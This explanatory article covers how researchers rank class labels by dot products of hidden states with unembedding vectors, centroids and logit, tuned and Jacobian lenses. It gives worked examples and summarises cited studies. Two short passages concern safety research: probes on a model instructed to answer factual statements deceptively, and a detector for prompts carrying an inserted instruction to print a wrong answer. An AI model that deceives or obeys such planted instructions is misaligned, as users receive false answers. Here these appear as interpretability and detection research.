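# Using dot products between hidden states and class representations to explain which category a language model predicts

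## Hidden states, class representations and similarity scores

A language model can sort texts into categories by answering with a word. Given a film review and the cue "Sentiment:", it outputs "positive" or "negative". Given a line of dialogue and the cue "Emotion:", it outputs "sad", "afraid" or another word from a list. The model computes this word using vectors, which are ordered lists of often several thousand numbers. To explain an answer, researchers often take one of these vectors from just before the model responds, compare it with one vector for each category, and rank the categories by similarity. They usually measure similarity with the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

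When categories are ranked by the dot product of their vectors with a hidden state, the top category is often the one the model goes on to name. How much this agreement explains depends on where the category vectors came from. Some are part of the model, which uses their dot products to compute its answer. Researchers build others from examples, and a ranking based on those may match the model's answer even though it played no part in producing it.

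### How a transformer classifies a text

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as making two additions to the vector at every position. First, an attention block gathers information from that position and earlier ones and adds the result to the vector. A feed-forward block then computes another vector from the updated vector alone and adds that too.

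Each layer only adds to the vector at a position, so the vector is always the original embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and layers pass information through it. A layer can still cancel an earlier layer's output by adding its negative.

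A hidden state, written h, is the value of the residual stream at one token position after one layer. A model with 32 layers that processes a prompt of 50 tokens produces 1,600 hidden states, so identifying one requires both a position and a layer. For classification, the position is normally the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the next token from there. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "I like this movie. Sentiment:" and takes h from the final colon. The colon's embedding contains no information about the movie, so any such information in h after the last layer came from earlier positions through attention.

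After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of h with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding vector. The result is the token's logit, a raw score that the softmax function converts into a probability. If "positive" has the highest logit, a model that picks the most likely token outputs "positive". A token that names a class, such as "positive" here, is called a label token.

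The model can take on a new classification task through in-context learning, without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training. The user puts a few labelled examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt before the text to classify, called the query, and the model continues the pattern. Yang and colleagues use eight demonstrations in most of their experiments. Because the demonstrations come earlier in the prompt, attention can draw on them when the layers build h, the vector at the final colon. Adding demonstrations therefore changes h for the same query and may change the model's answer, while the unembedding vectors stay the same.

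### Where class representations come from

A class representation c is a vector that stands for one class and has as many entries as h. Researchers obtain it in several ways.

The simplest class representation is the unembedding vector of the label token, which the model already contains. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) describes this as the typical practice in in-context learning. The same paper proposes using a centroid, the average of the hidden states of the class's examples, and computes it from 16 labelled prompts per class. In *Fine-Grained Emotion Recognition via In-Context Learning*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2025) run the same dialogue through the model twice, once with the target emotion named in the instruction and once with a randomly chosen emotion in its place. They subtract one hidden state from the other and extract the main direction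 that these differences share across many dialogues. A lens vector serves the same purpose as an unembedding vector, but at an earlier layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* derives one for each vocabulary token by averaging, over many contexts, the effect that a small change in an early hidden state has on that token's logit.

A centroid also depends on whether the examples are grouped by their correct labels or by the model's answers. *Token-based Decision Criteria* uses the correct labels, so an example that the model would get wrong still counts towards its true class. Grouping the same examples by the model's answers would give different centroids, which would arguably describe the model's behaviour better but the texts less well.

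Each class's score is the similarity between the hidden state h and that class's vector c. A readout is a rule that turns these scores into a statement, and the most common one is to name the class with the highest score.

### Three measures of similarity

The dot product of two vectors with d entries is

h·c = h₁c₁ + h₂c₂ + … + h_d c_d.

The dot product of a hidden state h and a class vector c equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so a class can score highly because its vector points the same way as h or merely because it is long. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both lengths, which gives a number between −1 and 1. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between h and c, so a smaller number means a closer match.

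Unlike cosines and distances, the dot product can be split into one term for the embedding and one for each layer. This works because h is the sum of their contributions, so h·c is the sum of each contribution's dot product with c. In practice, this lets a researcher measure how much of a class score came from a particular layer.

When only two classes, A and B, are in play, the winner under the dot product depends on a single quantity:

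h·c_A − h·c_B = h·(c_A − c_B).

Class A scores higher than class B when h · (c_A − c_B) is positive, and lower when it is negative. The component of h at right angles to c_A − c_B changes both scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which is higher. *Token-based Decision Criteria* plots hidden states for "positive" and "negative" restaurant reviews against this direction, using unembedding vectors as the class representations, and each point's coordinate along it is the difference between the two logits. With more than two classes, there is one such difference for each pair.

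A two-dimensional example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Let h = (2, 1), c_A = (1, 0.5) and c_B = (3, 0).

| Measure | Class A | Class B | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 2.5 | 6 | B |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.89 | A |
| Euclidean distance | 1.12 | 1.41 | A |
| Dot product after subtracting (2, 0) from h | 0.5 | 0 | A |

The vector c_A points in the same direction as h, so their cosine is 1. But c_B is almost three times as long as c_A, and under the dot product its length outweighs its slightly worse angle. The difference c_A − c_B is (−2, 0.5), and its dot product with h is −3.5, so B scores 3.5 higher than A. Doubling h would double both scores and leave B ahead. For a single query, the length of h never changes the order of the classes under either the dot product or the cosine.

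The last row of the table covers the case where (2, 0) is the average hidden state over many queries. That part of h is then common background and doesn't indicate what this query is about, yet it contributes 2 points to A's score and all 6 points of B's. Subtracting it from h leaves (0, 1), which gives A the highest score.

It matters which vector the mean is subtracted from. Subtracting (2, 0) from c_A and c_B, but not from h, lowers both dot products by 4, to −1.5 and 2, so B still scores higher. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of emotion in language models, subtracts a grand mean from the average vector of each emotion. This kind of subtraction lowers every class's dot product by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. A ranking by cosine can change, however. In the example, the cosines become −0.6 for A and 0.89 for B, which reverses their order.

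None of the three measures is correct in general. If c_A and c_B are the unembedding vectors of two label tokens and h is the final vector that the model compares with them, the model uses the dot product, so it answers B whatever the cosines are. If a researcher built the class vectors instead, the model's computation does not determine which measure to use. *Token-based Decision Criteria* assigns each query to the nearest centroid by Euclidean distance and reports that cosine similarity works equally well. Ren and colleagues average dot products over all layers.

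### What a ranking can be evidence for

Suppose that a ranking puts "sad" first for a line of dialogue. This might support the claim that the model will answer "sad", which we can check against the model's outputs, or the claim that "sad" is the correct answer, which we can check against the true labels. It might also support a stronger claim, that the comparison between h and the class representations is part of how the model reaches its answer. Evidence for this claim has to come from an intervention, which means editing the hidden state or another part of the model to see whether the output changes.

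The claims about the model's answer are easy to confuse with those about the correct answer, because a good classifier is usually right. The invented results below, for six film reviews, show the difference.

| Query | Correct answer | Model's answer | Top class, ranking 1 | Top class, ranking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish." | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| "I have already booked to see it again." | positive | positive | positive | positive |
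| "Dreadful acting and a worse script." | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| "I left after half an hour." | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| "Not one dull minute." | positive | negative | negative | positive |
| "I wanted so much to love this." | negative | positive | positive | negative |

Ranking 1 matches the model on all six queries and the correct answer on four, while Ranking 2 matches the correct answer on all six and the model on four. They differ only in the last two rows, where the model is wrong. Such rows may be rare in a real test set. If a model is right on 90% of queries, a ranking that always matches the correct answer will agree with the model on 90% of them, even though it matches none of the model's mistakes. Agreement with the model therefore also needs to be reported separately for the queries the model gets wrong.

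*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports an extreme real case. A model with 0.6 billion parameters was asked whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half of them did, but the model answered YES every time. Ranking YES and NO by their logits therefore always predicts the model's answer, but gives the correct answer only half the time. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a classifier that scores a hidden state by a weighted sum of its entries, on hidden states from a middle layer. Given a randomly chosen pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the probe scored the valid one higher about 96% of the time, even for logical structures absent from its training data.

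Most of that information was already present in the two logits. The YES logit minus the NO logit tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it never fell below zero. In about 89% of random pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the larger gap. Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81% by moving the cut-off from zero to a fitted value, without changing the class scores. The gap could therefore give a fair estimate of the correct answer even when the top class, which is the model's answer, was wrong.

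*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports a more even split on planning tasks, where both a probe and the model judged whether candidate answers were valid. On average, the probe was right on 66% of samples and the model's output on 50%. The probe was right and the output wrong on 32% of samples, and both were wrong on 18%. These figures imply that both were right on about 34%, so they agreed on about 52% of samples. The probe was therefore nearly useless for predicting the model's judgements, even though it judged the candidates more accurately.

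Neither kind of accuracy shows that the model uses the information in a hidden state, because later layers may ignore it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this caution about probes in general in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. There is little doubt about use at the output layer, where the model itself computes the dot products with the unembedding vectors. Whether the model uses the information remains an open question for centroids, for directions from paired prompts and for anything measured at an earlier layer.

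Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the directions that carry weight in a probe also affect the model's output. Their model answered True or False to factual statements under instructions to deceive. They split the hidden state into many component directions and removed some of them. Removing directions that carried weight in the probe and to which the model's output was also sensitive flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing equally large sets that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The 6% figure suggests that the probe's own directions had some effect, but a high weight in the probe was a poor guide to what changed the answer.

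*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. Replacing some middle-layer vectors changed the model's answer, although a probe could recover little about the count from those vectors. A poor ranking at some layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer plays no part in the decision.

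## Label scores at the final layer

At the output layer, the model computes the dot product of the hidden state with each label token's unembedding vector. Without a bias term, ranking the labels by these dot products gives the same order as ranking them by probability. Researchers also compute these dot products for hidden states from earlier layers, although the model itself computes them only at the output layer.

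### From hidden state to answer

The model first normalizes the final hidden state h to keep its size steady, producing a vector ĥ. Ferrando and colleagues describe two versions of this step. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each result by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared entry.

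The model then multiplies ĥ by the unembedding matrix, which holds every token's unembedding vector u. Some models add a bias b, a fixed number for each token that doesn't depend on the text. The logit of token i is

z_i = ĥ·u_i + b_i,

and the softmax function gives its probability among the V tokens of the vocabulary:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_V)).

Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the most probable token. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so it sometimes outputs a lower-ranked label.

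The exponential function always increases and every token has the same denominator, so a higher logit always means a higher probability. For two labels, A and B, the denominator cancels:

p_A / p_B = exp(z_A − z_B).

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit means little on its own. If the model has a bias term, the dot products alone can rank the labels differently than the model does unless the bias is added.

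Suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors, no bias, and RMSNorm with all learned weights equal to 1. If h = (7, 1), the average squared entry is (49 + 1)/2 = 25, so the root mean square is 5 and ĥ = (1.4, 0.2).

| Label token | Unembedding vector | Logit | Exponential of logit | Probability among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sad" | (2, 1) | 3 | 20.1 | 0.67 |
| "afraid" | (1, 3) | 2 | 7.4 | 0.24 |
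| "angry" | (1, −2) | 1 | 2.7 | 0.09 |

"Sad" leads "afraid" by one logit, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely.

### Splitting a logit difference by component

Since h is a sum of vectors, researchers can ask how much each part of the model contributed to that lead. The parts can be smaller than layers: an attention block consists of several attention heads, each of which adds its own vector to h. Normalization complicates the split, because the number it divides by depends on the whole of h. Ferrando and colleagues deal with this by holding that number, the scale s, fixed at its value for the query in question. In the example's simple model, the difference between two logits is then

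z_A − z_B = r_1·(u_A − u_B)/s + r_2·(u_A − u_B)/s + …,

where r_1, r_2 and so on are the vectors that the components added to h. For layer normalization, researchers fold the learned weights and the mean subtraction into the unembedding vectors, and the learned constants add a term that is the same for every query.

Suppose three components produced h = (7, 1). The difference between the vectors for "sad" and "afraid" is (1, −2), and s is 5.

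| Component | Vector added to h | Contribution to "sad" minus "afraid" |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (1, 1) | −0.2 |
| Attention head | (4, −2) | +1.6 |
| Feed-forward block | (2, 2) | −0.4 |
| Total | (7, 1) | +1.0 |

The attention head favoured "sad", while the other two components favoured "afraid". The logit of "sad" alone would be misleading here, because the feed-forward block raised it by 1.2 but raised the logit of "afraid" by 1.6.

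Removing a component can change the scores by a different amount than its contribution, because removal also changes the root mean square. Without the head, h = (3, 3), whose root mean square is 3, and "afraid" leads by 1. Subtracting the head's 1.6 from the total instead gives "afraid" a lead of 0.6. In a real model, later layers would also receive a different input and might add different vectors.

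The split also leaves out how the model computed the hidden state. For example, an early head might copy the news of a death to the last position in a form that doesn't affect the label logits, and a later feed-forward block might use it to raise the logit for "sad". The split would attribute this increase entirely to the feed-forward block, although it depended on both. The final scores are exact, but they explain little. They show which labels were close and which components directly raised the score of one of them, but saying that "sad" had the highest logit only restates that the model was most likely to output "sad".

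### Competition from other tokens

A label's probability depends on the logits of every token in the vocabulary, including those that aren't labels. Suppose the example model also has the token "The", with vector (3, −1). Its logit is 4, so its probability is 64%, and the probability of "sad" falls to 24%. "Sad" is still 2.7 times as likely as "afraid", but a greedy reply now begins with "The". A readout restricted to the three labels gives the same result with or without "The" in the vocabulary.

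*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the top token in the vocabulary was a valid label. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it was valid 86% of the time for Qwen-2-7B, but only 11% for Phi-4-14B and 9.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The highest-scoring label from Llama-3.1-8B was still correct on 63% of questions, so the ranking of the labels carried information about the correct answer even though the model's top token was usually not a valid label.

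The researchers then began each reply for the model with the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", a technique known as prefilling. Llama's top token was then a valid label 99% of the time, and the accuracy of its best label rose to 68%. Phi-4-14B's top token was a valid label only 41% of the time, so prefilling doesn't always solve the problem.

A ranking of labels can also be useless when all of them are improbable. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that quoted a reading-comprehension question ending with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked how many out of 100 readers, given only a short note about the passage, would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most likely first token was an answer letter, and the five numbers together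 had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 still produces a forecast, but across three Qwen3 models the forecasts were no better than chance at telling which questions a reader model would get right. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 49% to 62%.

Low probability is a warning sign, but the ranking can still be informative. Guo and colleagues also had the Qwen3 models judge whether their own answers were true or false. The tokens "True" and "False" had a median combined probability below one in ten million, and the probability of "True" alone didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. But the ratio of "True" to "False" was higher for the right answer in 66% of right-wrong pairs on MMLU and 86% on a set of trivia questions. A likely reason is that the probability of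 "True" depends on the softmax denominator, which changes from query to query with the scores of unrelated tokens, while the ratio between two labels doesn't depend on that denominator.

### Long labels and synonyms

When a label spans several tokens, its probability is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Each factor comes from a different hidden state, so no single dot product is the label's score. The product also tends to shrink as labels get longer, so researchers often average the log-probabilities over the tokens instead.

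Scoring only the first token avoids this, as long as each label starts with a different token. Guo and colleagues tested five numeric ratings with a space before each. On Qwen3-4B, the space raised the probability of the ratings' first tokens from almost nothing to 99%. But in all seven models they checked, the added space became the first token of every rating, so the first-token scores couldn't distinguish the ratings.

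Synonyms cause a different problem, which Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) call surface form competition. In one of their examples, a model has to choose what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "whirlpool bath", "puddle", "cup" and "coffee cup". The model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't an option. The correct option, "whirlpool bath", then gets little probability and can score lower than "puddle".

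Their correction divides each option's probability by its probability after a short generic string, such as "? the answer is:". An option scores highly if the question makes it much more likely than the generic string does. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 61% to 67% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, and from 33% to 58% on the science questions of OpenBookQA. On the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, it lowered accuracy from 74% to 63%.

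According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), counting synonyms can't change the top option if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If those options have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, and unlisted strings have a total of 0.10, giving all of the 0.10 to the second option would only bring it to 0.40.

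### Preferences for certain labels

Some labels score highly even when there is nothing to classify. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review as demonstrations, followed by the query "N/A". An unbiased model would split its probability evenly between the two labels, but GPT-3 assigned 61.8% to "Positive".

"Calibrate Before Use" traces GPT-3's preference for certain labels to three sources. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt and labels that appeared near the end of it. With three positive demonstrations followed by one negative, a small GPT-3 model answered "Negative" almost 90% of the time. GPT-3 also favoured words that are common in ordinary text. On a topic-classification task with equally many examples per class, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

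Contextual calibration corrects a model's bias toward certain labels by dividing each label's probability by the probability that label gets for an empty query such as "N/A". Suppose a real review gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative", while the empty query gets 61.8% and 38.2%. Dividing gives 0.94 and 1.10, so the calibrated answer is "Negative". Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

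The same correction has a simple form in terms of vectors. Dividing two probabilities amounts to subtracting their logits, apart from a constant that all labels share. If ĥ₀ is the normalized hidden state for the empty query, calibration ranks the labels by

(ĥ − ĥ₀)·u_i.

The token biases cancel, and so does the part of the hidden state that the prompt produces without a real query. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities over three empty queries, so the formula only approximates their procedure.

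Calibration and the synonym correction are both meant to make the scores better at identifying the correct answer. The model still chooses its next token from the uncorrected logits, so those are the right scores for predicting its output. A more radical change is to replace the unembedding vectors with centroids.

### First-token scores and written answers

Even an exact prediction of the next token may miss the model's answer. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests, may open with "Sure" or decline to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used a trained classifier to extract the answer from the full reply and compared it with the highest-scoring label at the first token. They found the following on MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter:

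| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Mixtral is almost equally accurate whether its answer is taken from the first-token ranking or from the text it writes, but the two answers differ on one question in eleven. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the ranking matches what the model writes.

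On survey questions about public issues, the smallest Llama model's first-token scores and written answers disagreed 66% of the time, partly because the model often refused to answer. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question with the line "Answer: C" in the prompt, the first-token scores of Llama 2 70B favoured C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told the model to start with a single letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. Their follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that when the two kinds of answer disagreed, the written answers were also more robust to changes in the prompt.

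In these cases, the logits correctly give the probabilities of the next token, but that token isn't the answer. A valid label can also mislead. Cappelletti and colleagues point out that "A" may be the first word of "A possible answer could be C".

Newer models still have this problem, although the later studies don't repeat the same comparison. Cappelletti and colleagues (2025) found low rates of valid labels in models released after Llama 2. In experiments by Guo and colleagues (2026), "True" and "False" together had a median probability below 0.001% even in Qwen2.5-72B. Both groups tested open models that answered without reasoning first.

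The choice of position matters more for a model that reasons before answering, because its first token normally begins the reasoning. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) inserted an empty reasoning section and read the token scores after it. These scores apply to the first token of the actual reply, but the model produces that token without having reasoned.

Other researchers read the scores during the reasoning. *STEP* (2026) cuts off the written reasoning after each step and computes the probability of every candidate answer from the logits of its first token. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) also reads answer logits after each step, in several families of reasoning models. The models typically moved from early guesses to a stable, confident answer, often within a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning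 by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

Label scores from before the switch may therefore predict an answer that the model later abandons, while later scores usually match the final answer. The unembedding vectors are fixed, so the change comes from the hidden state. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five models, which wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after a trial answer first matched the final one. This measure may place the decision too early, because the first match can be a lucky guess that the model drops and later returns to.

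### Tokens that can never win

The dot product also limits which tokens can come first at all. In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved that a token can never have the highest logit if its unembedding vector lies inside the convex hull of the others and the model has no bias. The convex hull of a set of vectors contains all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If u₀ is such an average, then

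u₀ = λ₁u₁ + … + λ_k u_k,

ĥ·u₀ = λ₁(ĥ·u₁) + … + λ_k(ĥ·u_k) ≤ the largest of ĥ·u₁, …, ĥ·u_k.

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so some other token always scores at least as high. If u₀ lies strictly inside the hull, its token can't tie for the highest score unless ĥ is zero. For example, if the vector for "neutral" were halfway between those for "positive" and "negative", its logit would always be the average of theirs. "Neutral" could then never score higher than both, even for a neutral text.

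A bias can allow the model to predict such a token. When ĥ is close to zero, so are all the dot products, and the token with the largest bias gets the highest score wherever its vector lies. Demeter and colleagues found only small biases in the model they checked and concluded that these made little difference.

The experiments used small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. In a network with 50-dimensional vectors, an approximate search classified 6,155 words as inside the hull. Each word's highest probability on the training text averaged just 0.004% for the top 500 of these interior words, compared with 44% for the top 500 other words. With 200 dimensions, the search found only 2,064 interior words.

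*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) presents an exact test, which includes the bias, for whether any hidden state would put a given token first. A fast search settles most cases, and linear programming, a method for solving systems of linear inequalities, decides the rest. The test found no impossible tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2. It found some in 13 of 143 translation models, but nearly all were rare fragments or noise. Common label words such as "positive" and "sad" are therefore unlikely to be affected.

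## Label scores at earlier layers

To score labels at an earlier layer, a researcher first has to choose the class representations. A lens provides one for every token in the vocabulary. The three lenses below start from a label token's unembedding vector u but make different assumptions about how the remaining layers change the hidden state.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, introduced in nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020), uses u unchanged. It applies the output layer's normalization and dot products to an earlier hidden state h. Since every remaining layer only adds to h, this gives the logits the model would produce if those layers added nothing.

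In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, the top token was often nonsense in the early layers, then a plausible guess, then the model's final choice. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the top token was "oreceptor" at an earlier layer and "oregressive" at later ones. But the final choice didn't always rise gradually. In a text that repeated the words "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", yet the word ranked low until the last layers. A label's low rank in the middle of the model is therefore weak evidence that the model won't choose it.

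The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist points out, each layer could rotate its input before doing anything else, which would preserve all the information but make the dot products with u meaningless. He suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to its input, so it can easily leave the existing coordinates alone. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

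*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lens gives poor results on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the last token of the input. For a prompt ending in "Sentiment:", this kind of readout would return the colon.

Even where the lens gives sensible tokens, it can favour some of them regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's average output probabilities. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For comparison, the outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times as large as the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. Such a bias could give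 "negative" the highest label score at a middle layer for most film reviews, including positive ones.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues learns a correction for each layer. It multiplies h by a matrix A, adds a constant vector b, and then applies the logit lens to the result. Leaving normalization aside, the score of token i is

(Ah + b)·u_i = h·(Aᵀu_i) + b·u_i,

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The class representation is therefore Aᵀu_i, and each token also gets a constant b·u_i that is the same for every text.

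Belrose and colleagues chose A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final next-token probabilities and the lens's probabilities, averaged over ordinary text. They kept the model's own weights fixed and used no class labels. The lens was trained to match the model's output, whether or not that output was correct. Training a full set of lenses took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

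The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every layer of the models tested. It also worked on GPT-Neo and BLOOM. In one layer of Pythia 410M, directions that affected the lens's output more when erased also tended to affect the model's output more, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

In one experiment, they ran Pythia 12B on nine tasks, with and without an inserted instruction to print a wrong answer, and recorded the log-probability of each answer option at every layer. A detector trained only on normal prompts used these scores to pick out the altered prompts almost perfectly on five tasks, including classifying film reviews. A simpler check, which measured how unusual the hidden state was at one middle layer, did equally well on those five tasks.

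### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens is fitted to the model's output, while the Jacobian lens is calculated from how the model responds to small changes. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

Take the hidden state h at some layer and position t, and add a tiny vector δ to it. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden state at position t. Attention can also carry it to later positions, so it may alter the final hidden states there too. For a small enough δ, the change at position t′ is approximately a matrix times δ. This matrix is the Jacobian, written

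∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t.

The Jacobian's entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final hidden state changes as entry j of the earlier layer's hidden state h changes.

A Jacobian depends on the prompt and on both positions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over source positions t, over target positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. The result is one matrix J per layer:

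J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts.

The lens then uses J in place of all the remaining layers. It multiplies h by J, normalizes the result and takes dot products with the unembedding vectors. Leaving normalization aside again,

(Jh)·u_i = h·(Jᵀu_i).

The class representation for token i is Jᵀu_i, which is row i of W_U J, where W_U is the unembedding matrix. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes RMSNorm by folding its learned weights into the class representation and dividing every token's score by the same scale. The division doesn't change how the tokens rank.

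Gurnee and colleagues usually measured the effect on the second-to-last layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

The averaging is meant to separate the model's general disposition to say a word from how it uses a hidden state in one context. Suppose h has two entries, one for sadness and one for whether the text is in Spanish. Three prompts give the model different rules for Spanish texts. The table lists how much the logit of "sad" rises per unit of each entry.

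| Instruction in the prompt | Sadness entry | Spanish entry |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "sad" if the text is in Spanish | 1 | 2 |
| Answer "happy" if the text is in Spanish | 1 | −1 |
| Answer "afraid" if the text is in Spanish | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | 0 |

For a neutral Spanish text, h might be (0, 3). The effects from the first prompt alone would give "sad" a score of 6, while the average effects give it 0. Averaging keeps the word's link with sadness, which holds in every prompt, and removes its link with Spanish, which comes from one instruction.

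This is a drawback for classification. Under the first instruction, the model should answer "sad", but the averaged score doesn't reflect that at this layer. The lens shows what a direction usually leads the model to say, which can differ from its effect in the current prompt.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe this preference more generally in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. The lens favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer, have similar effects across token positions and behave consistently across contexts.

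Positions contribute unequally to the average. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), Yan, Ding and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the total effect. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour, while others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. Keeping only the 10–20% of positions with the largest effects made the lens better at recovering intermediate concepts.

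A small example shows how the three lenses can rank labels differently for the same hidden state. Let h = (1, 3), with unembedding vectors (2, 1) for "sad" and (1, 3) for "afraid". Suppose the remaining layers swap the two coordinates on average, so that J turns (1, 3) into (3, 1). Let the tuned lens use the same matrix and add the constant vector (0, 1). The scores without normalization are:

| Lens | Vector for "sad" | Vector for "afraid" | Score of "sad" | Score of "afraid" |
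|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 5 | 10 |
| Jacobian lens | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 7 | 6 |
| Tuned lens | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 7 + 1 = 8 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

The logit lens scores "afraid" highest because it uses the coordinates in the wrong order. The tuned lens corrects the order but still scores "afraid" highest, because its constant adds 3 points to that label's score for every text. In a real model, the matrices of the tuned and Jacobian lenses would also differ.

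### What each lens recovers

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that required the model to work out an unstated word. For example, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted a word as recovered if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for many values of k into one score.

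The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for multi-step recall and word association, but large for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry sets, where the readout position was just before a full stop or a line break.

The ranking was nearly reversed when the lenses were used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as its training objective would suggest, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. A researcher therefore has reason to prefer the tuned lens for predicting a one-word answer from a middle layer, and the Jacobian lens for finding the steps behind that answer.

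To compute the recovery score, the researchers look for a word they already knew, at the layer where it ranks highest. The score doesn't penalize a lens for also listing words that play no part in the computation, so it gives little indication of how far to trust a top token when the right one is unknown.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt required the model to identify Mars and then its colour. The Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" in lower ones. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onward, which correctly predicted the answer but didn't show the earlier step of identifying Mars.

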